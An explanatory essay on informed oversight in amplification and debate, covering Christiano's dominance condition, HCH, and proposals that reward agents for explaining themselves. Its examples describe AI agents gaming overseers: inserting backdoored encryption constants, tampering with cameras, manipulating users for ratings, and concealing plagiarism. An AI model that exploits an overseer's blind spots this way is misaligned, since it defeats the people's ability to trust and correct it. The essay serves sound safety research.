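# How well informed an overseer must be, relative to the AI it supervises, in amplification and debate

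## The problem of overseeing a system that knows things you do not

Amplification and debate are two methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Researchers at OpenAI published papers on both in 2018. In each method, an *overseer* evaluates the output of an AI system, the *agent*, and developers train the agent on those evaluations. The overseer may be a person, another AI system or a combination of the two. If the agent knows something about its own work that the overseer does not, the overseer may approve work that only looks good. How much an overseer must know, relative to the agent, is therefore a central question for both methods.

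Code review is a simple example. An AI agent writes a change to a company's login software, and a reviewer with a few years' experience, who is a weaker programmer than the agent, scores it from 0 to 10. The reviewer reads the code, runs the tests, finds nothing wrong and gives it a 9. But the change is secure only if a certain library clears its memory after each login, and the current version of that library does not. Nothing in the code would lead the reviewer to this fact, but the agent learned it from its training data, and knows it at least in the sense that its choice of code depends on it.

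An obvious remedy is a superior overseer, which can mean at least four things here. The company could hire a more skilled reviewer, who writes better code than the agent does. She may still not know about the library's fault, since greater overall skill doesn't guarantee knowing every fact the agent knows. The company could give her more computing resources or more time, which helps if she can work out the missing fact from what she already has. It could give her more evidence, such as server logs, old bug reports, or even the agent's training data, which helps if she can find in a few million files the regularity that the agent's training extracted from them. Or it could make sure that she knows each relevant fact the agent used in choosing this code. Even a beginner could meet this last requirement here if a colleague told her about the library's fault.

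An overseer can have more skill and resources than the agent it supervises and still lack relevant facts that the agent knows. Suppose the agent writes an encryption routine containing a long constant that should be random, but derives the constant from a secret number that lets whoever holds it read the encrypted traffic. A far more able cryptographer with a thousand times the agent's computing power may be unable to tell this constant from a random one, but the agent knows the difference because it derived the constant. Researchers use the term *informed oversight* for the general problem of rewarding an agent correctly when it may know relevant facts about its own output that the overseer lacks.

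### How an evaluation becomes a reward

A machine-learning system needs what OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* calls a training signal, a way to evaluate how well the system is doing. In reinforcement learning, the signal is a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent to make outputs with high rewards more likely. People are too slow to score every output by hand. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes the usual solution, in which a second model learns from users' feedback to predict their evaluations and supplies the rewards while the agent trains.

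Suppose *V* is how good a piece of code really is and *R* is the overseer's estimate of it. The training algorithm has access only to *R*. If one version of the login code is slow but secure, with *V* = 7 and *R* = 7, and another is fast but leaks passwords, with *V* = 1 and *R* = 9, training favours the leaky one. Over many rounds the agent becomes good at whatever raises *R*, which is real quality where the overseer can recognise it but can be only the appearance of quality elsewhere. This can happen even if nobody designed the agent to deceive. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of an agent rewarded for the satisfaction that users report. Satisfaction is a fair proxy for long-term benefit until an agent optimises it hard, when the agent may deceive users or manipulate them into giving high ratings. *Eliciting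 latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a starker case, in which a system plans actions by predicting what cameras will show. Some of those plans tamper with the cameras so that the predicted pictures look fine whatever is really happening, and the people judging the plans lack the prediction model's information that the pictures are false.

An overseer's errors are dangerous when the agent can predict them, because training can teach the agent to exploit them. If a tired reviewer is randomly a point too generous or a point too harsh, the errors average out over thousands of reviews. An estimate that is sensible given what the overseer knows can therefore still be a bad reward. It must also be a good estimate given what the agent knows.

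### Expectation and conditional expectation

The *expectation* of an uncertain quantity is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a manager believes that 90 of every 100 changes the agent writes are sound, each worth 10 points to the company, and that 10 have a security hole, each costing 40. If *X* is the worth of the next change, then

𝔼[*X*] = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−40) = 5.

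A *conditional expectation* is the same average after taking some piece of information into account. Say the company has a scanner that flags 8 of the 10 changes with holes, and also, wrongly, 12 of the 90 sound ones. Of the 20 flagged changes, 8 have holes, so

𝔼[*X* | flagged] = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−40) = −10.

Only 2 of the 80 unflagged changes have holes, so 𝔼[*X* | not flagged] is 8.75, where the bar means "given". Weighting the two expected values by how often each case occurs gives the original value, 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 8.75 = 5.

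Now suppose the agent has the scanner and the overseer doesn't. She gives every change a reward of 5, which is right on average. But because flagged and unflagged changes earn the same reward, training doesn't teach the agent to avoid the flagged ones. If the flagged changes look a little neater and she gives them a 6, training pushes the agent towards changes with an expected worth of −10.

The manager can also condition on somebody's opinion. Suppose she learns that a senior engineer values a change at 2 and that the agent's behaviour implies a value of 9. If her expectation then settles at 2, and nothing else she learned about the two opinions would change it, she is trusting the engineer to have already accounted for anything useful the agent knows. Christiano's condition on overseers, which he calls dominance, generalises this kind of trust.

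### Amplification

Amplification makes an overseer more capable by giving her copies of the agent to delegate to. Christiano and colleagues write *H* for a human expert, *X* for the agent and Amplify^*H*(*X*) for the expert working with several copies of the agent. Given a question, *H* thinks of a helpful subquestion and asks *X* to answer it. She repeats this a few times, then answers the original question herself.

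Their worked example is a choice between two designs for a city's transit system. *H* might ask one copy of *X* which design would be more useful to travellers, another which would cost less, and a third what could go wrong with each. The cost question also comes up on its own during training, and *H* breaks it down by asking what comparable projects cost and how this one differs from them. Combining the answers takes value judgements as well as facts, because someone has to decide how much money convenience is worth. They hope that *X* learns those judgements as it becomes more competent.

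*X* then trains to predict the team's answers. At the beginning *X* answers at random and *H* does all the work. Soon *X* can reproduce the easy answers, so *H* can use it for the easy parts of harder questions, and *X* learns the answers to those. At each stage the team only has to be somewhat better than a single copy of *X* for *X* to have something to learn. The combination of *H* and her assistants is the *amplified overseer*. It can provide either answers for *X* to imitate or rewards. Christiano and colleagues suspect that developers would use it for rewards in many important applications, and that is the role at issue here. Their experiments used imitation on five small algorithmic problems, with a hand-written program in place of *H*. The training loop worked on those problems, but they acknowledge that the experiments could not test whether people can break real questions into useful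 parts.

### HCH

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealisation of where this process might lead. In HCH, a person answers questions with the help of a machine that perfectly imitates the answers she would give if she too had the machine. She is in effect consulting a copy of herself, who can consult further copies, and so on. This forms a tree of people, each of whom sees a question and the answers that come back from below. If everyone asks three subquestions and the tree stops ten levels down, the bottom level alone holds 59,049 people.

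Nobody could run such a tree, and amplification does not require it. An agent trained by amplification would at best approximate the tree's answers, probably by quite different internal steps. HCH is useful because it separates two sources of failure. Training may produce an agent that falls short of the tree's answers, or the tree itself may be unable to work out something the agent has learned, which even perfect training would not fix.

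### Debate

In debate the help comes from opposition. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, define a game in which two agents receive a question, state their answers and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides who gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss. The paper illustrates the game with the question of where to go on holiday:

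- Alice proposes Alaska.
- Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer.
- Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali.
- Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

The judge would have picked Bali after Bob's first turn, when she did not know about the passport problem, and Alaska after Alice's objection, when she did not know about the faster service. The game therefore ends when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns, rather than when the judge feels sure. The debaters did not list everything relevant to a holiday. They followed one line of argument, and if both chose their best moves, the outcome is evidence about all the arguments they left out.

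In debate, the judge can be much weaker than the debaters. Irving and colleagues compare her to a beginner watching two masters play Go. She cannot tell a good move from a bad one, but she can count the score at the end. They also draw on complexity theory for an idealised result about how far a limited judge could reach. Debate with a weaker judge depends on their central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they regard its truth in any given setting as an empirical question. The debaters must also be roughly equal in strength, since an agent that is too strong for its opponent can tell lies the opponent cannot refute.

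In amplification, an independent copy of the agent answers each subquestion and has no stake in the final answer, whereas in debate, the agents who address the subquestions each have an answer to defend. The debate judge relies on their disagreement to reveal what she does not know.

### What the overseer must be

One possible requirement is that the overseer actually be superior to the agent. Taken to its limit, this would mean having a more accurate belief about every quantity, and Christiano argues in *Towards formalizing universality* that no overseer could meet that standard. Even an overseer who knows everything the agent knows, plus one more fact, will sometimes have a less accurate belief because of that fact. For example, a manager without the scanner values a sound change at 5 when it is worth 10. With the scanner, she values the 12 sound changes that it wrongly flags at −10. The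 scanner improves her estimates on the whole but makes those 12 much worse. A requirement of actual superiority would therefore have to be weaker, perhaps only that the overseer know the particular facts on which the agent's output depends.

Christiano suggests a different kind of requirement, under which it is enough that *we expect* the amplified overseer to be better informed than the agent. If the agent then plans to trick the overseer, we do not expect the plan to work. He concedes that this is weaker than knowing that the plan will fail. He argues that people work on AI safety because they have reasons to expect something to go wrong, so a method that removes those reasons has dealt with the problem that prompted the work, even if things may still go wrong. But our expectation may be mistaken, and an agent that knows more than we do is well placed to exploit the mistake.

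The remaining possibility is that an overseer we know to be weaker than the agent can still evaluate it reliably, because the procedure makes up for what she does not know. Debate is the main candidate. Its weak point, as *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) observes, is that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw. Recent results are mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3%, based on their prior beliefs, to 57.6%, which still left them wrong on more than two questions in five. Hearing a single expert argue for one answer brought no such gain. The same paper casts doubt on whether debate helps when the judge is a weaker AI model, and adding more AI judges did not significantly improve their accuracy as a group.

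## An overseer that really is better informed

The easiest of these requirements to analyse is that the overseer really is better informed. Christiano's post *Adequate oversight* (February 2016) is about an overseer who has all of the agent's evidence and more. The agent maximises the overseer's estimate of its work's quality rather than the actual quality. This difference hardly matters if both are ideal reasoners, but it matters a great deal if they have limited time, and a second post, *The informed oversight problem* (March 2016), explains why.

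### Two ideal Bayesians

A *Bayesian* starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to every way the world might be, and revises those probabilities as evidence comes in. An *ideal* Bayesian does this instantly and without error, so it notices everything its evidence implies. In Christiano's model, the agent and the overseer are both ideal Bayesians, and the overseer's evidence is strictly finer than the agent's, meaning that she has everything the agent has observed and at least one thing it has not.

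As before, *V*(*a*) is the real worth of an action *a* and *R*(*a*) the reward for it. Call the agent's evidence *s* and the overseer's evidence *t*, where *t* includes *s*. The overseer pays her honest estimate:

*R*(*a*) = 𝔼[*V*(*a*) | *t*].

The agent does not know *t*, so it takes the action whose reward it expects to be highest. If the two share a prior, that expected reward is

𝔼[*R*(*a*) | *s*] = 𝔼[ 𝔼[*V*(*a*) | *t*] | *s* ] = 𝔼[*V*(*a*) | *s*].

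The last step uses the law of iterated expectations, which says that if you average a better-informed person's estimate over everything she might have learned, you get your own estimate. In the earlier example, the manager's two estimates with the scanner averaged to the 5 she began with. The action with the highest expected reward is therefore also the one with the highest expected worth, given what the agent knows, so an agent that cares only about its reward acts just as it would if it cared about the work.

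Suppose there are four equally likely worlds, grouped into two pairs. The agent knows only which pair it is in, and the overseer knows the exact world. The agent must choose between a risky action and a safe one.

| World | What the agent knows | Worth of the risky action | Worth of the safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "1 or 2" | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | "1 or 2" | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | "3 or 4" | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | "3 or 4" | −10 | 4 |

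In the first pair the risky action is worth 5 on average, so an agent doing its best would take it. In the second pair it is worth −2 on average, so the agent should choose the safe action. Now suppose the agent cares only about reward, and the overseer rewards each action with its actual value. In the first pair the agent expects the risky action to earn 10 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 5. It therefore makes the same choices as the agent doing its best. In world 2 it gets no reward for a decision that was sensible given what it knew, but over many rounds these low rewards average out with the high ones.

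The agent's choices are worth 4.5 on average across the four worlds. An agent that knew the exact world would choose the better action every time and average 6. The overseer's extra knowledge doesn't make up that difference, because she only scores the action after the agent has chosen it. Her evaluation leads the agent to make the best choice it can with what it already knows.

If the two swap evidence, the overseer knows only the pair and the agent knows the exact world. She now gives the risky action a reward of 5 in both world 1 and world 2, so the agent takes it in world 2 even though it knows that the risky action is worth 0 there and the safe action is worth 4. In world 3 she expects the risky action to be worth −2, so the agent takes the safe action even though it knows that the risky one is worth 6. The average is again 4.5. This time the agent knew enough to reach 6, but its extra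 knowledge didn't improve the result, just as it didn't when only the agent had the scanner.

### The hybrid prior

Two ideal Bayesians can have different priors. The agent then uses its own prior to predict what the overseer will observe, and the overseer uses hers to turn those observations into an estimate. If *w* is the state of the world, the agent chooses as if it held the mixed belief

*P*_hybrid(*w*, *t*) = *P*_agent(*t*) × *P*_overseer(*w* | *t*).

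This is the *hybrid prior*, which combines the agent's beliefs about what the overseer will learn with the overseer's beliefs about what she will still be uncertain about when she gives the reward.

For example, suppose the agent thinks world 1 is three times as likely as world 2. The overseer will see which world it is, so her prior over the two worlds has no effect. Suppose the risky action pays its 10 in world 1 only if a supplier delivers on time, which neither of them can observe. The agent puts the chance of delivery at 90% and the overseer puts it at 60%. By the agent's own estimates, the risky action is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 10 = 6.75. The agent's expected reward for it uses the overseer's 60%, so it is 0.75 × 0.6 × 10 = 4.5, which is still more than the safe action's 4. If the overseer had put the chance at 50%, the expected reward would have been 3.75 and the agent would have chosen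 the safe action.

So when the overseer and the agent have different priors, maximising the overseer's estimate is only nearly as good as the agent doing its best. The loss is small if her judgement is sound on the questions her evidence leaves open, and it disappears if her evidence settles every question. Developers who trust the overseer's judgement more than the agent's may even prefer the hybrid.

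### What the agent finds out while it works

An ideal Bayesian who has all the agent's evidence also has all its conclusions. Real reasoners need time to reach conclusions, and two of them with the same evidence will reach different ones. For example, the agent that derived its encryption constant from a secret number knew something that a much better cryptographer could not work out.

While the agent works out what to do, then, it picks up facts that are not in the overseer's evidence *t* in any form she can use. Call these facts *c*. The derivation above needed *t* to include everything the agent knows, and the agent now knows *s* and *c*. jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, calls an estimate *efficient* relative to the agent if the agent cannot predict which way it is wrong, and the reward now has to meet that standard. In symbols,

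𝔼[*V*(*a*) − *R*(*a*) | *s*, *c*] = 0

for every action the agent might choose, where the expectation is the agent's. If this holds, maximising *R* and maximising *V* come to the same thing from where the agent stands. A smarter overseer does not guarantee it, because in the course of choosing an action the agent may have thoughts that she never has.

In one of jessicat's examples, an agent solves a Sudoku puzzle and hands in part of its solution. The overseer is the better solver and can find solutions of her own, but most of them disagree with the agent's fragment, so she can't tell whether the fragment belongs to a complete solution. The agent knows it does because it solved the whole puzzle.

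The agent also decides which of the overseer's estimates matter. Suppose it can choose among 1,000 plans. The overseer values 997 of them correctly, the best at 9, but mistakenly values the other three, which are harmful, at 12. She would score 99.7% on plans drawn at random, but an agent that searches for the highest reward will submit one of the three she misjudged nearly every time. A more capable overseer makes fewer mistakes, but that helps only if the agent can't find the ones that remain.

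### The informed oversight problem

Christiano's March post assumes that the overseer is stronger than the agent and aligned, meaning that she wants what the developers want and rewards the agent accordingly. It sets aside how anyone would obtain such an overseer or pay to run her. The task is to design a training procedure that makes the agent pursue the overseer's goals to the best of its ability. Even with these assumptions, the obvious procedure, in which she looks at each output and scores it, can fail.

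His main example is plagiarism. Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* describes a version in which the agent must write an original critical essay using a large library, and the overseer can look at only a small fraction of the books when she scores it. An agent that copies from one book needs to open only that book, and it knows which one it used. If the library has a million books and the overseer has time to compare the essay with 1,000 of them, she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching the copying. An overseer who reads ten times as fast still misses 99 cases in 100.

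In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) describe a similar case, in which a system that writes novels is much less intelligent than the person judging it. The system might disguise a stolen novel with a simple rewriting scheme that defeats a text search, although anyone who compared the two books would see the theft at once. Following Christiano, they conclude that it is not enough for the judge to be more intelligent, because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect.

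Christiano's toy model removes any stylistic clues that a sufficiently clever overseer might notice. It uses an *oracle*, a black box that gives a fixed but random-looking answer to every question. The only way to learn an answer is to ask. The overseer and the agent can each ask only a limited number of questions, but the overseer can ask far more.

In one version, questions are 100 bits long and answers are 200 bits long, and the agent must output a 200-bit string that is not the answer to any question. It can do this honestly by tossing a coin 200 times, since the chance of hitting an answer is about 1 in 10³⁰. Or it can cheat by asking the oracle one random question and copying the answer. To catch this, the overseer would have to find that question among roughly 10³⁰ possibilities. If she asked a billion questions a second for a year, she would have about a 1 in 40 trillion chance of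 finding it. She therefore has to give both kinds of string the same reward, although the agent knows which kind it has produced.

The overseer could refuse to reward anything she does not fully understand. In the toy model, she would reject every string, including the honest ones. In realistic work, she would reject every plan that succeeds for reasons that are hard to discover, and those may be the plans that make a capable agent worth having. It is also unclear how much she would have to understand before rewarding an action, since any action has some consequences she has not traced.

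### Paying the agent to explain itself

The agent has the missing fact, so a natural idea is to pay for it. As Taylor and colleagues report, Christiano suggested training the agent to output a report along with its action, to help the overseer evaluate it. For a story, the report might list the works it borrows from. The agent would then maximise

*R* + *λI*,

where *I* measures how informative the report is and *λ* is the weight on information. Suppose the agent has three options for its essay:

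| What the agent submits | *R* | *I* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| An original essay and a list of influences | 6 | 1 | 6 + *λ* |
| A copied essay and no admission | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| A copied essay and a full admission | 1 | 5 | 1 + 5*λ* |

If *λ* is below 1.6, the agent does best by copying and keeping quiet. Above 1.6, it does best by copying and confessing, because a copied essay gives it more to confess. No weight makes the original essay the best choice. In general, a small weight leaves the agent free to hide what would count against it, while a large weight leads it to choose actions that give it more to reveal. With other numbers, a weight in between can work. For instance, if the unadmitted copy earned only 6.5, the original would be the best choice at *λ* = 1. But developers would have to find a weight that worked for every kind of deception open to the agent, including kinds they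 had not thought of. Taylor and colleagues raise a related difficulty with the report itself. A list of sources would expose plagiarism, but nobody knows what form of report would be open-ended enough to expose an unforeseen offence.

A comment on Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a copy of jessicat's entry, explains why some cases are easier. In the Sudoku example, the agent can prove that its fragment is good by showing the full solution, and it has an incentive to do so because the proof raises its reward. In the oracle example, the agent can give a short proof that a string is bad by naming the question the string answers, but there is no short proof that a string came from coin tosses, so the hard part is getting the agent to argue against its own work.

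William Saunders's 2017 proposal, *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, tries to remove the agent's reason for keeping quiet. The overseer scores each action before she reads the explanation that comes with it, but she uses what she learned from all the earlier explanations. She rewards an explanation only for information that is new to her. The first time the agent submits a copied essay and admits to the copying, it earns 9 for the essay and 5*λ* for the admission, so it loses nothing by confessing. The next time, she recognizes the trick. The copied essay earns 1 and the repeated admission earns nothing, so an original essay, which earns at least 6, scores higher. Each submission is a separate episode, so the agent gains nothing by saving a trick for later.

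This resolves the conflict between looking good and explaining, but it relies on each explanation teaching the overseer about a whole class of actions. If the agent reveals the rewriting scheme it used to disguise a stolen novel, she can look for that scheme in future. If it reveals only which book it copied, she still has the other 999,999 to learn about. The oracle model is worse, since learning the question behind one string does not help her recognise the next. Saunders acknowledges that the proposal does not help where no generalisable explanation exists. He adds that the agent would be hard to train, because it gets the high reward for each type of explanation only once, and that it may carry out a trick for some time before it can explain it well enough. While new tricks remain, the agent earns more reward by inventing one than by honest work, so the overseer must keep the outputs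 from doing harm while she learns from them.

Saunders's *Improbable Oversight* uses punishment instead. If the overseer has a tiny chance of detecting a forbidden action, she can fine the agent in inverse proportion to that chance. If there are a million books and she has time to check one at random, a fine of 10 million points turns the copied essay's reward of 9 into an expected −1. By the same arithmetic, if she can check one random question in the oracle model, she needs a fine of more than 10³¹ points, imposed so rarely that an agent learning from experience would never encounter it. Saunders assumes that the agent understands the reward scheme without having to experience the fine. He also notes some perverse effects. For example, an agent unsure whether its essay accidentally resembles an existing book would rather write about an obscure blog post than about Shakespeare, because far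 more books on Shakespeare exist for it to resemble.

Another proposal, *Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective*, rewards the agent for making its outputs unpredictable as well as good. This could help in the oracle model, because 200 coin tosses contain 200 bits of randomness and the answer to a random 100-bit question contains at most 100. But the reward depends on measuring that randomness, and a reply on the same page points out that a second model trained to estimate it from the outputs can't tell the two kinds of string apart either, for the same reason that the overseer can't.

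### Knowing the fact behind the output

Greater general ability therefore helps only when it happens to reveal the fact a particular output depends on, such as which book the agent copied or what question it asked the oracle. More diligence may not reveal it either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI coding agents. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but they did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

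A single fact can outweigh an otherwise sensible judgement. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that proposes a fast retrieval from a high shelf. The operator knows how much she values each outcome and thinks there is a 30% chance that the retrieval is hazardous. Her expected payoff is 0.7 × 430 + 0.3 × (−840) = 49, so she would let it go ahead. But the robot's sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, which makes the expected payoff −840. The robot could ask her to intervene, which would reduce their payoff by 100, but it expects her to wave the request through, so it doesn't ask. If both understood a request to mean "this is hazardous", she would stop the robot and they would lose only the 100. One fact from a source she can believe would be enough, without any improvement in her judgement.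 Tong's robot has no motive to send a false signal because it shares the operator's goals, but an agent trained to maximise its overseer's approval may well have one.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that the overseer should know everything the AI "knew" when it produced its output, and should correctly endorse the output in light of that knowledge. This requirement does not mention superiority. It covers all the information the AI contains, including habits from training that it cannot put into words but that affect its output, much as unconscious biases affect a person's actions. It does not cover harm the AI could not have foreseen, such as an unexpectedly destructive property of a compound it designed.

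The overseer could ask the agent for this knowledge, but the agent may lie. jessicat considers letting the overseer see the agent's thought processes as well as its output. This would reveal the question put to the oracle, but only to an overseer who understands how the agent's mind is built. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* likewise relies on a dishonest answer leaving a trace in the system's cognition, and it leaves open whether informed oversight will work in practice. Even with such access, an overseer would find it hard to show that she had missed nothing. Christiano's 2019 condition instead concerns what we should expect her to know.

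## Being better informed from someone's point of view

We need to define "better informed" before we can expect the overseer to be better informed than the agent. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano compares their beliefs directly, treating each set as a list of estimates of every quantity anyone might ask about. He rejects comparing how much evidence each side has because that would miss the cases he cares about most, in which two reasoners draw different conclusions from the same data. He also rejects comparing their knowledge because he has no idea how to define knowledge or justified belief.

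### Why nobody is more accurate about everything

As the security scanner's false alarms showed, learning something true can make some estimates worse, so nobody can be more accurate about every quantity. Suppose, for example, that it rains on 30 days in every 100. Dark clouds appear on 40 mornings, and it rains on 24 of those days and on 6 of the other 60. Ben never looks at the sky and forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day. Ann looks, and forecasts 60% on dark mornings and 10% on clear ones. If rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome is 0.21 for Ben and 0.15 for Ann, so looking helps on average. But Ann's forecast is further from the outcome than Ben's on the 16 dark days that stay dry and the 6 clear days that turn wet.

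Ann can't avoid this by reasoning more carefully. When she sees dark clouds, her probability for "dark clouds and rain" rises from 24% to 60%, and for "dark clouds and no rain" from 16% to 40%. One of those statements is false, so her belief about it has become less accurate. This happens whenever a true fact rules out some possibilities and leaves several others open, because the remaining false ones become more probable along with the true one.

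### The dominance formula

Christiano's solution is to judge the two sets of beliefs from a third. He calls the beliefs that do the judging 𝔼, and says that 𝔼¹ *dominates* 𝔼² from the viewpoint of 𝔼 if, for every bounded quantity *X* and every "nice" property Φ,

𝔼[*X* | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[ 𝔼¹[*X*] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²) ].

In the code review example, the symbols could stand for the following:

- 𝔼 is the manager's beliefs, which serve as the viewpoint.
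- 𝔼¹ is the amplified overseer's beliefs and 𝔼² is the agent's, assuming that there is some reasonable way to attribute beliefs to the agent.
- *X* is any quantity that stays within fixed limits, such as one that is 1 if the code is secure and 0 if it isn't.
- Φ is something the manager might learn about the overseer's and the agent's beliefs, such as "the overseer's estimate is higher than the agent's".

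The left side is what the manager expects *X* to be after learning Φ. The right side is what she then expects the overseer's estimate of *X* to be. The right side has one expectation inside another because she may not know that estimate.

Suppose the overseer dominates the agent from her viewpoint, and she learns that the overseer's estimate is about 0.6 and the agent's is about 0.3. The right side is then about 0.6, so the left side must be too. She can't adopt the agent's 0.3 or average the two estimates to get 0.45.

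Whether she should trust the overseer this much depends on what she believes about such cases. Say she is thinking about 100 changes that the overseer rates at 0.6. The agent's estimate is 0.3 for half of them and 0.9 for the other half. Here are two things she might believe about how many are secure:

| What the manager believes | Agent's estimate is 0.3 | Agent's estimate is 0.9 | All changes |
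|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's estimate adds nothing | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 60 of 100 |
| The agent's estimate adds something | 15 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 60 of 100 |

In both rows the overseer's 0.6 is right on average, so you couldn't detect a problem by checking her record alone. But only the first row is consistent with dominance. In the second, learning that the agent's estimate is 0.3 should move hers from 0.6 to 0.3. The formula has to hold for every nice Φ about both sets of beliefs because the overseer is supposed to have already accounted for anything useful the agent believes.

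The word "nice" limits what the manager can learn. Christiano pictures each set of beliefs as an infinite table of numbers and asks that Φ be simple to define and *open*. A property is open if, whenever it holds, a finite number of entries read to a finite number of decimal places are enough to prove it. For example, "the overseer's estimate is between 0.59 and 0.61" is open, but "the overseer's estimate is exactly 0.6" isn't, because no number of decimal places would confirm it.

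The limit is needed because a quantity can depend on the overseer's own estimate of it. For example, let *X* be 1 if the overseer's estimate of *X* is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 0.4 makes *X* equal to 1, an estimate of 0.7 makes it equal to 0, and no estimate equals the *X* it produces. The formula must therefore fail if the manager can learn the estimate exactly. If she can learn it only approximately, the formula can hold, because the estimate can be so close to 0.5 that she can't tell which side it is on, and she then also expects *X* to be about 0.5. Openness alone doesn't guarantee this, since "the estimate is below 0.5" is also an open property. Christiano also mentions continuity as a minimum condition, which would allow only information that varies gradually with the estimates, but he isn't sure he has found exactly the right property.

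### What dominance demands

Dominance requires the manager to adopt the overseer's estimate once she learns it, even if it contradicts her own. Suppose she reviews the code herself, puts the chance that it is secure at 0.9, and then learns that the overseer's estimate is 0.2. She must move to 0.2, however good she thought her own reasons were. Even before she learns the overseer's estimate, hers must equal the average of the estimates she thinks the overseer might give, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she thinks the overseer will say either 0.2 or 1, then to hold an estimate of 0.9 she must believe there is a 7 in 8 chance that the overseer will say 1.

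This goes beyond Christiano's goal, which was only to define what it means for the overseer to be better informed than the agent. He doesn't regard the extra demand as a serious defect, because *universality* already implies it. Universality requires that a family of overseers be able to dominate every computation.

The overseer must also know everything the manager knows. Suppose the manager has tossed a coin and seen heads, and let *X* be 1 for heads. The left side of the formula is then 1 whatever Φ is. The overseer's estimate can't be higher than 1, so its expected value is 1 only if the manager is sure that the estimate is 1. A commenter on the post gives the example of a random number that someone has thought up. The number has nothing to do with the code, but an overseer who doesn't know it can't dominate the agent from that person's viewpoint. Christiano accepts this and writes that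 a debate judged by Alice can't be universal from his perspective unless he believes that Alice knows everything he knows. Whether an overseer passes the test therefore depends heavily on whose viewpoint is used.

Finally, trust depends on both the overseer's estimate and how the overseer reaches it. Suppose two programs both print 0.6 as the chance that some code is secure. One calculates the figure by running 10,000 tests, and the other prints 0.6 because somebody typed it in. If the manager's own estimate is 0.8, learning the first program's output may reasonably move her to 0.6, but the second program's output gives her no reason to move. So 𝔼¹ in the formula stands for whatever this procedure concludes, not for a particular list of numbers. Two procedures can produce identical lists even when only one of them dominates the agent.

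### A weaker formula and a counterexample

The commenter who raised the random number proposed a different condition:

𝔼[*X* | 𝔼¹[*X*]] = 𝔼[*X* | 𝔼¹[*X*], Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

Under this condition, once the manager knows the overseer's estimate of *X*, learning anything else about the overseer's or the agent's beliefs doesn't change her estimate of *X*. She no longer has to adopt the overseer's estimate as her own. If *X* is the number she thought up, she already knows it, so both sides equal that number and the condition holds.

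Christiano replied that the overseer still needs to know what the manager knows. In his counterexample, *Y* is a bit (0 or 1) that the manager knows and the overseer doesn't. *Z*[0] and *Z*[1] are hard-to-estimate quantities that the overseer and the agent both know, but the manager knows neither quantity. The quantity in question is *X* = *Z*[*Y*].

For example, suppose the company uses one of two libraries, and only the manager knows that it is library 1. The overseer and the agent both know that library 0 has 2 faults and library 1 has 8. The overseer thinks the two libraries are equally likely to be in use, so she estimates *X*, the number of faults in the company's library, at 5. If the manager has no reason to think either library is worse, she also expects 5 faults after learning this estimate. When the manager then learns that the agent believes library 1 has 8 faults, she raises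 her estimate to 8. The commenter's condition fails, even though the agent knows nothing about the libraries that the overseer doesn't.

The example would no longer be a problem if the manager could see all the overseer's beliefs instead of just her estimate of *X*. The manager would see that the overseer also estimates that library 1 has 8 faults, so the agent's opinion would add nothing. But a reward is a single number, and an overseer who bases it on an estimate of 5 faults will give the wrong reward, whatever else she knows, unless somebody tells her which library the company uses.

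### Experts who are unsure of themselves

In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called *Reflection* for this kind of trust in one's own future opinions. If you learn that tomorrow you will be 70% confident of something, you should be 70% confident of it now. Haim Gaifman (1988) extended the idea to experts in general. On his account, a source is an expert for you if you would adopt its probability on learning it. *Deference Done Right* lists several other candidates for experts in this sense, including highly rational agents, objective chances and the probabilities that the evidence supports.

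Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, state Reflection for an expert's opinions as a whole. In Christiano's notation it becomes

𝔼[*X* | 𝔼¹ = *ρ*] = *ρ*[*X*],

where *ρ* is a complete set of opinions that the expert might turn out to have. Apart from the restriction to nice properties, dominance amounts to Reflection plus the requirement that 𝔼² add nothing once you know 𝔼¹.

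Reflection doesn't work for an expert who is *modest*, meaning that she is not certain that her opinions are the ones to defer to. In one of the paper's examples, either *a* or *b* is true and the evidence is ambiguous. The evidence supports 70% confidence in *a* if *a* is true, and 40% if *b* is true. The "expert" here is whatever opinion the evidence supports. If you learn that this is 70%, you can be certain of *a*, because the evidence supports that figure only if *a* is true. But Reflection requires you to be 70% confident. Because of this conflict, no one who thinks that an expert might be modest can satisfy Reflection.

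Dominance has the same problem, and the restriction to nice properties doesn't help. "The expert's estimate is between 0.6 and 0.8" is a simple, open property, but given that information, you should expect *a* with certainty and the expert's estimate to be 0.7. This could matter in practice, because an overseer made up of people and AI assistants is unlikely to be certain that its considered view is the one the evidence supports.

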